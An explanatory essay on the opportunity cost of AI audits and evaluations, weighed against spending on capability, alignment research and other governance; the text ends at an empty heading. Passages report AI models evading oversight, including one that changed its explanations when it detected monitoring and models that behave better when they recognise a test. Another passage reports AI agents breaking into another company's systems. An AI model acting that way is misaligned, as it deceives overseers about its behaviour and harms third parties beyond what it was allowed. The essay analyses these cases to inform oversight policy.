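# The opportunity cost of AI governance infrastructure: audits compared with capability, alignment and other governance spending

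## What AI governance spending is and what it gives up

AI governance spending is the money that companies, governments and charitable funders put into checking how AI developers behave. It pays for tests of AI models, written safety records, staff who deal with regulators, and outside reviews. The money, computing power, skilled people and months that a review takes up could instead go to building stronger models, serving customers, research on making models safer, or other kinds of oversight. The opportunity cost of a check is the value of the best alternative use of those resources.

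In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House. In it they pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge did not specify how much auditing or evaluation is enough, or what the companies should give up to do it.

### What the spending buys

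An AI company's governance infrastructure is the standing set of people, tools, records and procedures that insiders or outsiders use to check its conduct. The basic component is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. If the model is very capable at hacking or biology, the developer may add safeguards against misuse. If it lies or does things it wasn't assigned, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. The tests have known weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that are informative outside the settings of the test.

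Documentation includes system cards, which describe a model's behaviour and risks; safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe; release checklists; and records of who decided what. It also includes incident reports, which describe what happened when a model did something its developer did not intend. These reports can take a lot of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Compliance staff maintain these records and handle the company's duties under laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

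In a third-party audit, an independent organisation with access to non-public information checks a company's safety and security claims. The work required depends on how much assurance the audit is meant to provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, working mostly through the interface customers use, with limited internal information. The second level takes months at least and adds internal documents, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff across several departments. The third is a multiyear engagement with full access to the models. The fourth is continuous verification meant to catch deliberate deception. Neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

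Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees directly. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Such arrangements need their own protocols, and someone at the company has to run each one. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflict-of-interest disclosures and notice periods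 before publication.

Audits compete for these resources with five other kinds of work, which can be hard to separate. Capability research makes models more powerful. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Security protects models and trade secrets from theft, which has already happened at at least two leading AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other governance work includes testing by government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

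One activity can belong under several of these headings. ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that Goodfire, one of four outside groups OpenAI has brought in, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment, and that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. That work could count as audit, alignment research or product development.

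### Opportunity cost and the invoice

In an invented example, a company agrees to an audit with a fee of $200,000. The auditors also need ten of its senior researchers for a month to explain training runs, find records and reproduce old tests. The company pays each researcher $80,000 a month. Without the audit, the ten would have spent the month on a new training method, work the company values at $300,000 per researcher.

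The audit fee is $200,000. The opportunity cost is $3.2 million, which is the fee plus ten lost months of work worth $300,000 each. This total excludes the $800,000 in staff pay because the company owes it with or without the audit.

The opportunity cost of the ten researchers' month depends on what they would otherwise have done. If they would have been waiting for a training run to finish, the cost is almost nothing. If the company could immediately hire ten equally good people for the same pay, it would lose only the extra $800,000 in wages, and the total would fall to $1 million. Only the most valuable alternative counts. If the researchers could have chosen between the $3 million training method and an alignment project worth $2 million, their month would still cost $3 million, because they could not have done both.

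Some audits use staff time and computing resources even though the auditor charges nothing. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that one of METR's recent reports on Anthropic drew on employee interviews and on internal data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks. It also reported that AI companies have given METR access and tokens (metered use of their models). According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, six people from Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for safety risks, are to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is 24 person-months of the assessors' time, not counting the time of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI will also supply tools, computing power and researchers who can provide context.

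### The value of the last unit

To decide whether to buy another audit, a company needs to compare its cost with its marginal value, meaning the value that one more audit adds, rather than with the average value of all audits so far. Suppose each audit costs $3.2 million, and the first in a year prevents $10 million of harm, the second $4 million more, and the third $1 million more. The average is $5 million per audit, which exceeds the cost, but the third audit costs $2.2 million more than the harm it prevents. Someone who defends another month of capability research by pointing to how much AI has achieved overall also confuses average value with marginal value.

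A scarce resource can cost an organisation more than its market price. Its shadow price is what one more unit would be worth to the organisation. In the example, a month of a senior researcher's time has a market price of $80,000 and a shadow price of $300,000, and the gap lasts as long as the company cannot hire more such people. Computing power can have the same gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. In a company like that, an hour of chip time for evaluators displaces other work, and the chip's rental price may well understate the loss.

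These ideas lead to a rule for dividing a budget: it is well divided when the last unit spent on each use adds the same value. If the last million dollars spent on audits adds $1.5 million of value and the last million spent on capability research adds $2 million, moving some money from audits to research brings a gain. As the money moves, the next dollar of research adds less and the next dollar of auditing adds more, until the two are level and there is nothing left to gain. In symbols, let a company spend x₁, x₂ and so on out of a fixed budget, and let Vᵢ(xᵢ) be the value it gets from use i. The best split satisfies

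V₁′(x₁) = V₂′(x₂) = … = λ

for every use that receives money. Each V′ is a marginal value, and λ is the shadow price of the budget itself, what one more dollar would add. A use whose very first dollar adds less than λ gets nothing.

Marginal values can be equal even when budgets are very unequal. Gan's model starts with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research, and a split like that could satisfy the rule. Whether it does depends on how fast returns fall. In the model, the less computing power customers keep, the more the next unit is worth to them. If value rises with the square root of computing power, for instance, cutting the customers' share from 45 to 20 percent makes their next unit 1.5 times as valuable.

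Even in theory, the rule doesn't quite fit audits. It assumes that spending can be divided into small steps, but half an audit may have much less than half the value of a full one. It also assumes that the uses of the money are independent, but safety work sometimes makes a model more capable as well.

### When the benefit is a harm that never happens

The larger difficulty is that nobody observes the main benefit of audits, which is preventing incidents, whereas customers' payments appear in the accounts every month.

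Suppose an AI incident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year. An audit that lowers the chance to 1.9 percent is worth $10 million, about three times the $3.2 million it costs. One that lowers it only to 1.99 percent is worth $1 million, less than its cost. Researchers can't distinguish the two from incident records, because detecting even the larger effect with ordinary statistical confidence would take roughly 150,000 company-years with audits and as many without, and only a handful of companies work at the frontier. The estimates therefore come from judgment. Gan describes the numerical results as a scenario built from risk judgments, not estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

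A clean audit report is ambiguous for the same reason. The audit may have been unnecessary, or the auditors may have missed something. The company may also have fixed problems because it knew auditors were coming, an effect that Brundage and colleagues consider likely.

A decision-maker can partly avoid this problem by asking which use of a resource removes the most risk for a given sacrifice, without putting a value on the harm. Gan does this by comparing how much danger each source of extra safety computing removes per unit of service that customers give up. This method helps rank safety measures, but it doesn't determine how large the sacrifice should be, and someone still has to guess how much each measure reduces risk.

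### Four resources that do not convert freely

An audit uses money, computing power, skilled people and calendar time. These often can't be exchanged freely for one another, so a single dollar figure may not cover them all.

One example is the review that followed a security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site, later extended to six. They had far too much material to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the reviewers said have much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Computing power thus replaced some human work but lowered the quality of the analysis. A larger grant would not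 have lengthened the visit. More reviewers would have helped, if OpenAI had admitted them and people with the right skills had been available.

Skilled evaluators are hard to hire quickly because they must be both expert and independent of the company under review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in assessing the most advanced models, including how such tests go wrong, and excludes people who hold equity in the company, which rules out many of the people who know its systems best. Cancelling an audit lets a company move its researchers to other research, but it doesn't give the lawyer who was drafting the compliance file the skills for alignment research.

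Even chips are not fully interchangeable. As Gan points out, in the same filing that describes a single pool, Anthropic warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated hardware that suits its needs poorly.

Calendar time is the most unusual of the four because an audit may use a great deal of it or hardly any. A review that must finish before a release delays the product and everyone waiting for it. A review that runs alongside development may delay nothing, and Reuters noted that AI companies present outside evaluators as a safeguard that does not slow them down. But a review that lags behind development becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

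### Who is choosing

Opportunity cost belongs to a particular decision-maker, and the same audit can be cheap for one and expensive for another.

A company could put the resources it spends on audits into capability research, customers, alignment research or security instead. Audits take up its own researchers' time, while much of the harm from a bad model would fall on other people. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage in the $10 billion example, the audit that is worth $10 million to society is worth only $1 million to the company, and the company will turn it down. Competition gives it another reason to refuse, because a developer that pays for audits when its rivals don't is at a disadvantage equal to the cost.

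When a government pays for AI audits, it gives up spending on its own testing bodies, law enforcement and everything else that taxes pay for, rather than on building a frontier model. It can also require audits by law, which costs the treasury little but may be expensive overall, because companies bear the compliance cost (the fees, staff time and delay involved in meeting a rule).

A philanthropic funder chooses among grants to evaluators such as METR, academic alignment research, and policy work. When METR reviews a company without charge, METR's donors pay for the review and give up some other grant. The company gives up staff time and access.

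Who should pay is unsettled, even among those now paying. Anthropic will itself fund the embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, Tom's Guide reported. Each arrangement puts the opportunity cost on a different party, which could have used the resources in different ways.

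People disagree about which kind of spending should come first. Some favor capability because they expect stronger models to bring such large benefits that diverting researchers and time to checks would lose more than it saves. Others favor alignment research because they think safe models can come only from research, even if checks can reveal dangerous ones. A third group favors governance, but would fund public testing bodies, law enforcement and other measures before audits of companies. Those who would fund audits first reply that without outside verification, nobody can tell whether the rest of the money is achieving what companies claim.

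## The case for spending on capability instead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. President Trump refused because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also called talk of an AI takeover a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agrees that the risks are overblown. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, thinks companies are free to be careful but shouldn't ask for rules that bind everyone else. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes similar criticism of the EU's AI Act from American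 technology companies, US politicians and members of the public, who complain that the law delays the newest models for Europe's 450 million people.

Most of these people object to slowing AI down, which is different from objecting to audits. The accord that companies signed at the White House that month even calls for audits, though IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that nothing in it is legally enforceable. The case for speed applies in full to an audit that holds up a release, but much of it does not apply to one that runs alongside development.

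### Benefits lost to delay

If stronger AI will eventually cure diseases that kill people now, a month's delay in building it means another month of deaths from those diseases. About 170,000 people die every day, so an audit that delayed cures for every cause of death by a month would lead to about five million more deaths, a far greater loss than the auditor's fee.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked this argument out in detail. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he assumes, they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

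(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 percent. Much depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom adds time. During each year of waiting some people die whom a successful launch would have saved, but safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion. These are some of the delays that maximise expected years of life, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

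| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research achieves nothing, waiting for it is pointless, and if it works very fast, the wait is short.

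The trade-off is clearest at the moment when waiting stops being worthwhile. Let P be the remaining risk, r the rate at which research lowers it, m₀ the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Bostrom's formulas imply that the time to launch is when

rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small allowance for the year of ordinary life. If m₀ is 1/40 and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the two sides are equal when P, the probability that launching kills everyone, is about 19 percent. Someone who accepts the model would therefore launch at a risk just below that.

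That threshold is too high, even on Bostrom's own terms. Spreading 40 remaining years of life evenly implies that 2.5 percent of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because so many people are young. At that death rate, the same equation gives a threshold of about 6 percent. For delays as short as an audit might cause, the model overstates the deaths from waiting roughly threefold.

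The results also depend on other assumptions. If a 50 percent risk can't be reduced, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once, but if future years of life are discounted by 3 percent a year, the best choice is never to launch.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and the best pause is often between a few months and a few years. He summarizes the approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then being ready to pause before putting it to full use. He doesn't think the analysis supports any particular policy by itself.

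The same paper contains an argument for audits. When Bostrom adds periodic safety tests to eight scenarios, the expected outcome improves in all of them, by 0.06 to 3.58 percent. In four, testing makes the average launch earlier, because good results are a reason to go ahead. The gains are measured in years of life and don't account for fees or staff time. They also depend on decision-makers acting on the results. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could become "safety theater", which adds cost and crowds out real work on risk.

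Critics mostly attack Bostrom's choice of whom and what to count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the analysis omits future generations and substitutes a calculation of well-being for what people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the probability of doom could stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model implies that it would be right to kill 96 percent of people for certain so that the other 4 percent could live 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

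Including future people changes the result. Bostrom earlier estimated that more than 10²³ people could live if humanity spreads through space, so even a minuscule cut in extinction risk would be worth more than saving billions of lives by moving faster. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes this reasoning and disputes it. One can fairly reply that governments mostly act for their living citizens, so Bostrom's focus on people alive today fits them better than an ethics that counts all future lives.

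An audit that delays a model by a month may not delay a cure by a month. Bostrom himself expects medical gains from systems just short of superintelligence to come slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach the world's patients. If the limit is the number of places in trials, a drug candidate found a month sooner waits a month longer to be tested.

### The national lead

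The second argument is that the American lead over China is short and will shrink if American companies stop for checks and Chinese ones don't. Sacks puts the lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project, which also thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped entirely. China's government has rejected a slowdown. The US government expects the leader to gain a great deal, and *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that rushed regulation would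 lose the race to China. Companies can make a similar argument, since a developer that holds back a model may lose customers to one that doesn't.

How much an audit shortens a company's lead depends on whether training stops during the review. Suppose a company releases three models a year and each waits two weeks for a review. If researchers keep training the next model during the reviews, customers wait but the lead in capability barely changes. If training stops for each review, the company loses six weeks a year, and a rival that never stopped would erase a six-month lead in a little over four years. The argument is therefore much stronger against mandatory halts than against embedded evaluators.

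The argument also assumes that the rival spends nothing on safety. China updated its AI safety framework in September 2026, though The Straits Times notes that the framework's safeguards are not meant to hold back Chinese AI companies. ByteDance has set up an alignment team. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. In September, the US and Chinese governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. All this reduces the disadvantage of the side that pays for audits, though it does not amount to equal restraint.

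A deeper reply is that winning has little value if the winner loses control of the technology. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat loss of control as a cost to both the developer and its rival. They find that pausing is in a state's own interest if that cost is high enough relative to the advantage of winning. They concede that the conditions for pausing seem limited at present, and that racing is hardest to avoid when two states are nearly level. This supports Sacks's argument, because a lead of a few months is close to level.

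But a lead also gives a country time to be cautious. Bostrom considers a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses some of its lead for extra precautions and remains ahead. If a country protects its lead by never using any of it for safety, the lead doesn't make anyone safer.

### Compliance costs and large laboratories

Some compliance costs are about the same for every firm. If record-keeping, legal advice and a yearly audit cost $2 million, a start-up with a $10 million budget would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a laboratory with a $10 billion budget would spend 0.02 percent. The large laboratory may even profit from these requirements if they drive away enough competitors.

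Sacks believes this is the purpose. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing "regulatory capture", or bending rules to a company's own advantage (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). He repeated the charge after Amodei's appeal in September 2026, adding that AI companies have a selfish reason to slow down because they could be liable if their products enable a damaging cyberattack.

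The main evidence for the charge is timing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheaper to use, and many of the leading ones are Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that they were about four months behind the best closed American models in September 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning US policymakers about the dangers of Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the appeals for a slowdown "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that opposes monopolies, fears that large developers could form a "safety cartel".

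Yet Loke, von Thun and Albergotti all think the companies' safety concerns are genuine. Trump wonders why business leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. His complaint conflicts with Sacks's, because rules that bankrupt the large laboratories can't also protect them.

A company can gain from a rule that also prevents harm, so the rule's design matters more than the motives behind it. The EU requires model evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports for general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk. A threshold like this spares the $10 million start-up. It would still cover a strong open-weight model, for safety as well as commercial reasons, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Von Thun would address the conflict of interest by keeping the checks, having public authorities write the safety rules, and strengthening competition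 law.

### Stronger models as tools for safety work

The last argument is that spending on capability also advances safety research. According to Gan, Amodei thinks safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier. Anthropic says its model Claude now leads 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing at the start of 2026, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If models can do alignment research too, slowing their development also slows the work that would make them safe. Gan also argues that delay prolongs exposure to the models already in use, and doesn't reduce the danger of training a stronger one unless somebody uses the time for safety research.

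However, the same tools also accelerate everything else. Anthropic's 26 percent covers all of its research and development, and the company estimates that safety monitoring uses 6 to 12 percent of its computing power, depending on the type of research. If most of the extra speed goes into building stronger models, safety work may improve and still fall further behind. Nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes, as Gan points out, so neither side can show which effect is larger.

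OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support both sides. In one test of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with Astra. But Tom's Hardware reported that when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and it changed its explanations when it detected that it was being watched. That difficulty makes skilled outside evaluators more useful, even though the model behaved better in the computer-use test.

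### When a dollar is better spent on capability

A company's profit from moving faster is a poor guide to society's gain, which may be larger or smaller. If an early release earns the company an extra $100 million, but $80 million of that comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a rival's model, only $20 million is new. Customers also gain from having a better model sooner, and for something like a cure, their gain could far exceed what the company can charge. But the company would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe.

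The case for moving money from audits to capability also depends on that money making capability arrive sooner. If progress rose in exact proportion to spending, a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year would reach its next advance less than three hours sooner by cancelling the $3.2 million audit from the earlier example and spending the money on capability. Even if this brought forward the end of nearly all deaths by the same amount of time, it would save about 20,000 people. The audit would be the better use of the money if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about two in a million.

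An audit that delays the launch of superintelligence has to reduce risk by much more. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a month's delay breaks even in Bostrom's model if it lowers that risk by 0.18 percentage points. At the actual death rate, 0.05 points would be enough. Both figures assume that a successful launch would extend lives as much as he supposes, and that people not yet born don't count. Relaxing either assumption makes the delay easier to justify.

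Capability is the better use of a dollar only if the money buys a real gain in speed, most of that gain is new to society, and the stronger model adds no more expected harm than benefit. The audit must also be worth little at the margin, either because the company's own tests and fear of lawsuits already lead it to find what auditors would, or because nobody would change a release in response to the audit.

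## The case for spending on alignment research instead

An audit can reveal that a model deceives its users, but researchers still have to work out how to build one that doesn't. Some people who worry about AI safety would therefore fund alignment research before audits. Lennart Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, thinks safety's share of AI companies' research should be "very high". Publication counts measure that share poorly because companies don't publish most of their capability work.

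The case depends on how much of the problem remains unsolved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that if safe AI mainly takes careful operation by people who care about the outcome, a company like Anthropic can probably manage it once it fixes some poor practices. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". Audits suit the first situation, because an outsider can check whether a company runs its safeguards properly, but in the second an auditor may only be able to confirm that nobody has a solution.

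Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, wants safety measures to remove as much risk as possible for the burden they place on a business. He is concerned that requirements that take a lot of work but achieve little will use up the time of the employees who care most about safety, since they usually do that work.

### What a finding is worth

Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden fault that would cause $100 million of damage after release. An audit catches such a fault 80 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Releasing the model brings in $60 million, and the company would pay for all the damage.

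If nobody knows how to repair the fault, the company's best response to a bad finding is to withhold the model. Withholding it avoids $100 million of damage but gives up $60 million, so the finding is worth $40 million. The audit has an 8 percent chance of producing such a finding, which makes the audit worth $3.2 million. The audit in the earlier example also cost $3.2 million, so the company gains nothing by buying it.

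Now suppose alignment researchers develop a repair that costs $10 million per model. A finding is then worth $90 million and the audit $7.2 million. In symbols, the audit is worth

p × d × (H − c),

where p is the chance of a fault, d the chance that the audit finds it, H the harm and c the cost of the cheapest adequate response. Better auditing raises d, and alignment research can lower c. If c is greater than H, the company will release the model whatever the auditors find, and the audit is worth nothing to it.

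Developers do fix some of the problems that tests find. But a company that retrains a model until it passes a test may have taught it only to pass that test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of all the company's models together, argues that this effect was small for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model in February 2026.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 researchers found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In some experiments, models misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals of that recognition. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test may pass an audit and then behave differently with customers.

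Suppose the faulty model in the example recognises the audit three times out of four and behaves well whenever it does. The audit's chance of finding the fault drops from 80 to 20 percent. Even with the $10 million repair available, the audit is now worth $1.8 million, less than it costs. The audit stops paying for itself once the model recognises it about 56 percent of the time.

A pass is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. Before the audit, the chance of a fault was 10 percent. A pass lowers it to about 2 percent if the model never recognises the test, but only to about 8 percent if it does so three times out of four. A company that doesn't know about the recognition will think a fault is four times less likely than it is, and may drop other precautions, in which case the audit could do more harm than good.

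Alignment research can restore some of the lost value. In its February report, Anthropic had to argue separately that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine the tests of its own behaviour. As evidence, the company tested whether its methods catch misalignment that researchers have deliberately planted in models, and it tried to examine Claude Opus 4.6's internal workings. Anthropic concluded that the model could not deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence, but it wants better methods as models become more able to subvert tests.

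A model's ability to recognise tests weakens only the parts of an audit that rely on its behaviour. Reviews of security budgets, records of who approved a release, interviews with employees and checks that safeguards are switched on keep most of their value. Test recognition is therefore a better reason to change what auditors examine than to cancel audits.

### Specialists and checklists

Audits and alignment research need many of the same people, because someone who can design a good test for deception can often also study its causes. People disagree about how many such people the evaluators have taken from research. In early 2026 someone at METR estimated that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical safety before joining. A critic replied with a list of 14 who had been part of the AI safety community for years and would probably be working on related projects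 if METR didn't exist.

The opportunity cost depends more on what these people would be doing now than on what they did before. A graduate who joins METR straight from university has left no safety job, but might otherwise have become an alignment researcher. But some of METR's staff came from policy or grant-making and might have gone back to it. Another critic guessed, without counting, that about 60 percent of the field's people and money had moved toward evaluations and the company commitments built on them.

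Formal requirements can also draw effort toward whatever is easy to document. A company can show an inspector forty tests and forty reports, while a researcher who spent a year on an idea that failed has much less to show, even if the idea was worth trying. Karnofsky sees a related danger inside companies, where employees who find a safety requirement unreasonable work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

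### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented case of safety requirements competing with other safety work. The first version, adopted in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. If a model reached one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the pause requirement.

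Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, thinks the old version pushed Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) in requests about chemical and biological weapons. He doubts that Anthropic would have managed this without such a policy, but he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

Karnofsky is more critical of the policy's effect on security. It led staff to concentrate on preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, partly by limiting how much data could leave the company's network. He worries that this took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. The next level of the policy would probably have required defences against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, and he saw no way to build them in time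 without a pause or something close to it. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon.

The threat of a pause also gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that its models hadn't crossed the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have forced the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he says he felt the pressure. He has a conflict of interest, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

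Anthropic's (2026) account of testing its models also supports the case for research. The company wrote that the science of testing models "isn't well-developed enough to provide dispositive answers". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

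Competition mattered too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That reason would apply even if the old requirements had directed every hour of safety work to its best use.

Instead of the old thresholds, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. It also separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

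Anthropic soon used the flexibility that Karnofsky wanted in the roadmap. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of some ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 and moved the resources to a broad set of ordinary security improvements. It expected the change to make its systems safer than the original plan would have. A binding deadline would have made that decision harder.

But little of the work on the roadmap is alignment research. Of the seven goals listed that May, two concerned security, two protection against misuse, one was a plan for policymakers and one was a system for recording and monitoring the company's AI development. Only one came under alignment, and it consisted largely of checking training data and assessing the model's behaviour. The episode is good evidence that fixed requirements can misdirect safety work, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic would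 have done more alignment research without them.

### What critics of the change replied

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They reason that breaking the commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and defends the release anyway will cause less alarm. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

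Still, the two researchers, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were fairly positive about the new policy. The loss of the commitment to pause worried them less than it did others, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and partly because the old policy had always let it relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. To strengthen the policy, they suggest that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would protect resources for safety work without fixing years in advance which safeguards to build.

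Others care more about the broken commitment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the episode as a matter of trust, because the commitments Anthropic abandoned included one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost it a lot commercially.

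As the dispute shows, an audit finding has value only if somebody acts on it, but the more a company stands to lose from a bad finding, the more reason it has to avoid one. Anthropic reduced the consequences partly so that its reports could be more honest. It could instead have kept the consequences and had outsiders do the measuring, since an evaluator with no equity in the company has less to lose from a pause.

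Version 3 went partway toward this, requiring outside review of a Risk Report only if the models were extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the public version. Karnofsky defends the high threshold, arguing that such reviews were new, a careless reviewer could do great damage, and truly independent reviewers were hard to find. Williams and Freund reply that a firm commitment to hire reviewers would encourage people to set up organisations that could do the work. Anthropic has since gone further than version 3 required by giving METR employee-level access.

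### How funders divide their money

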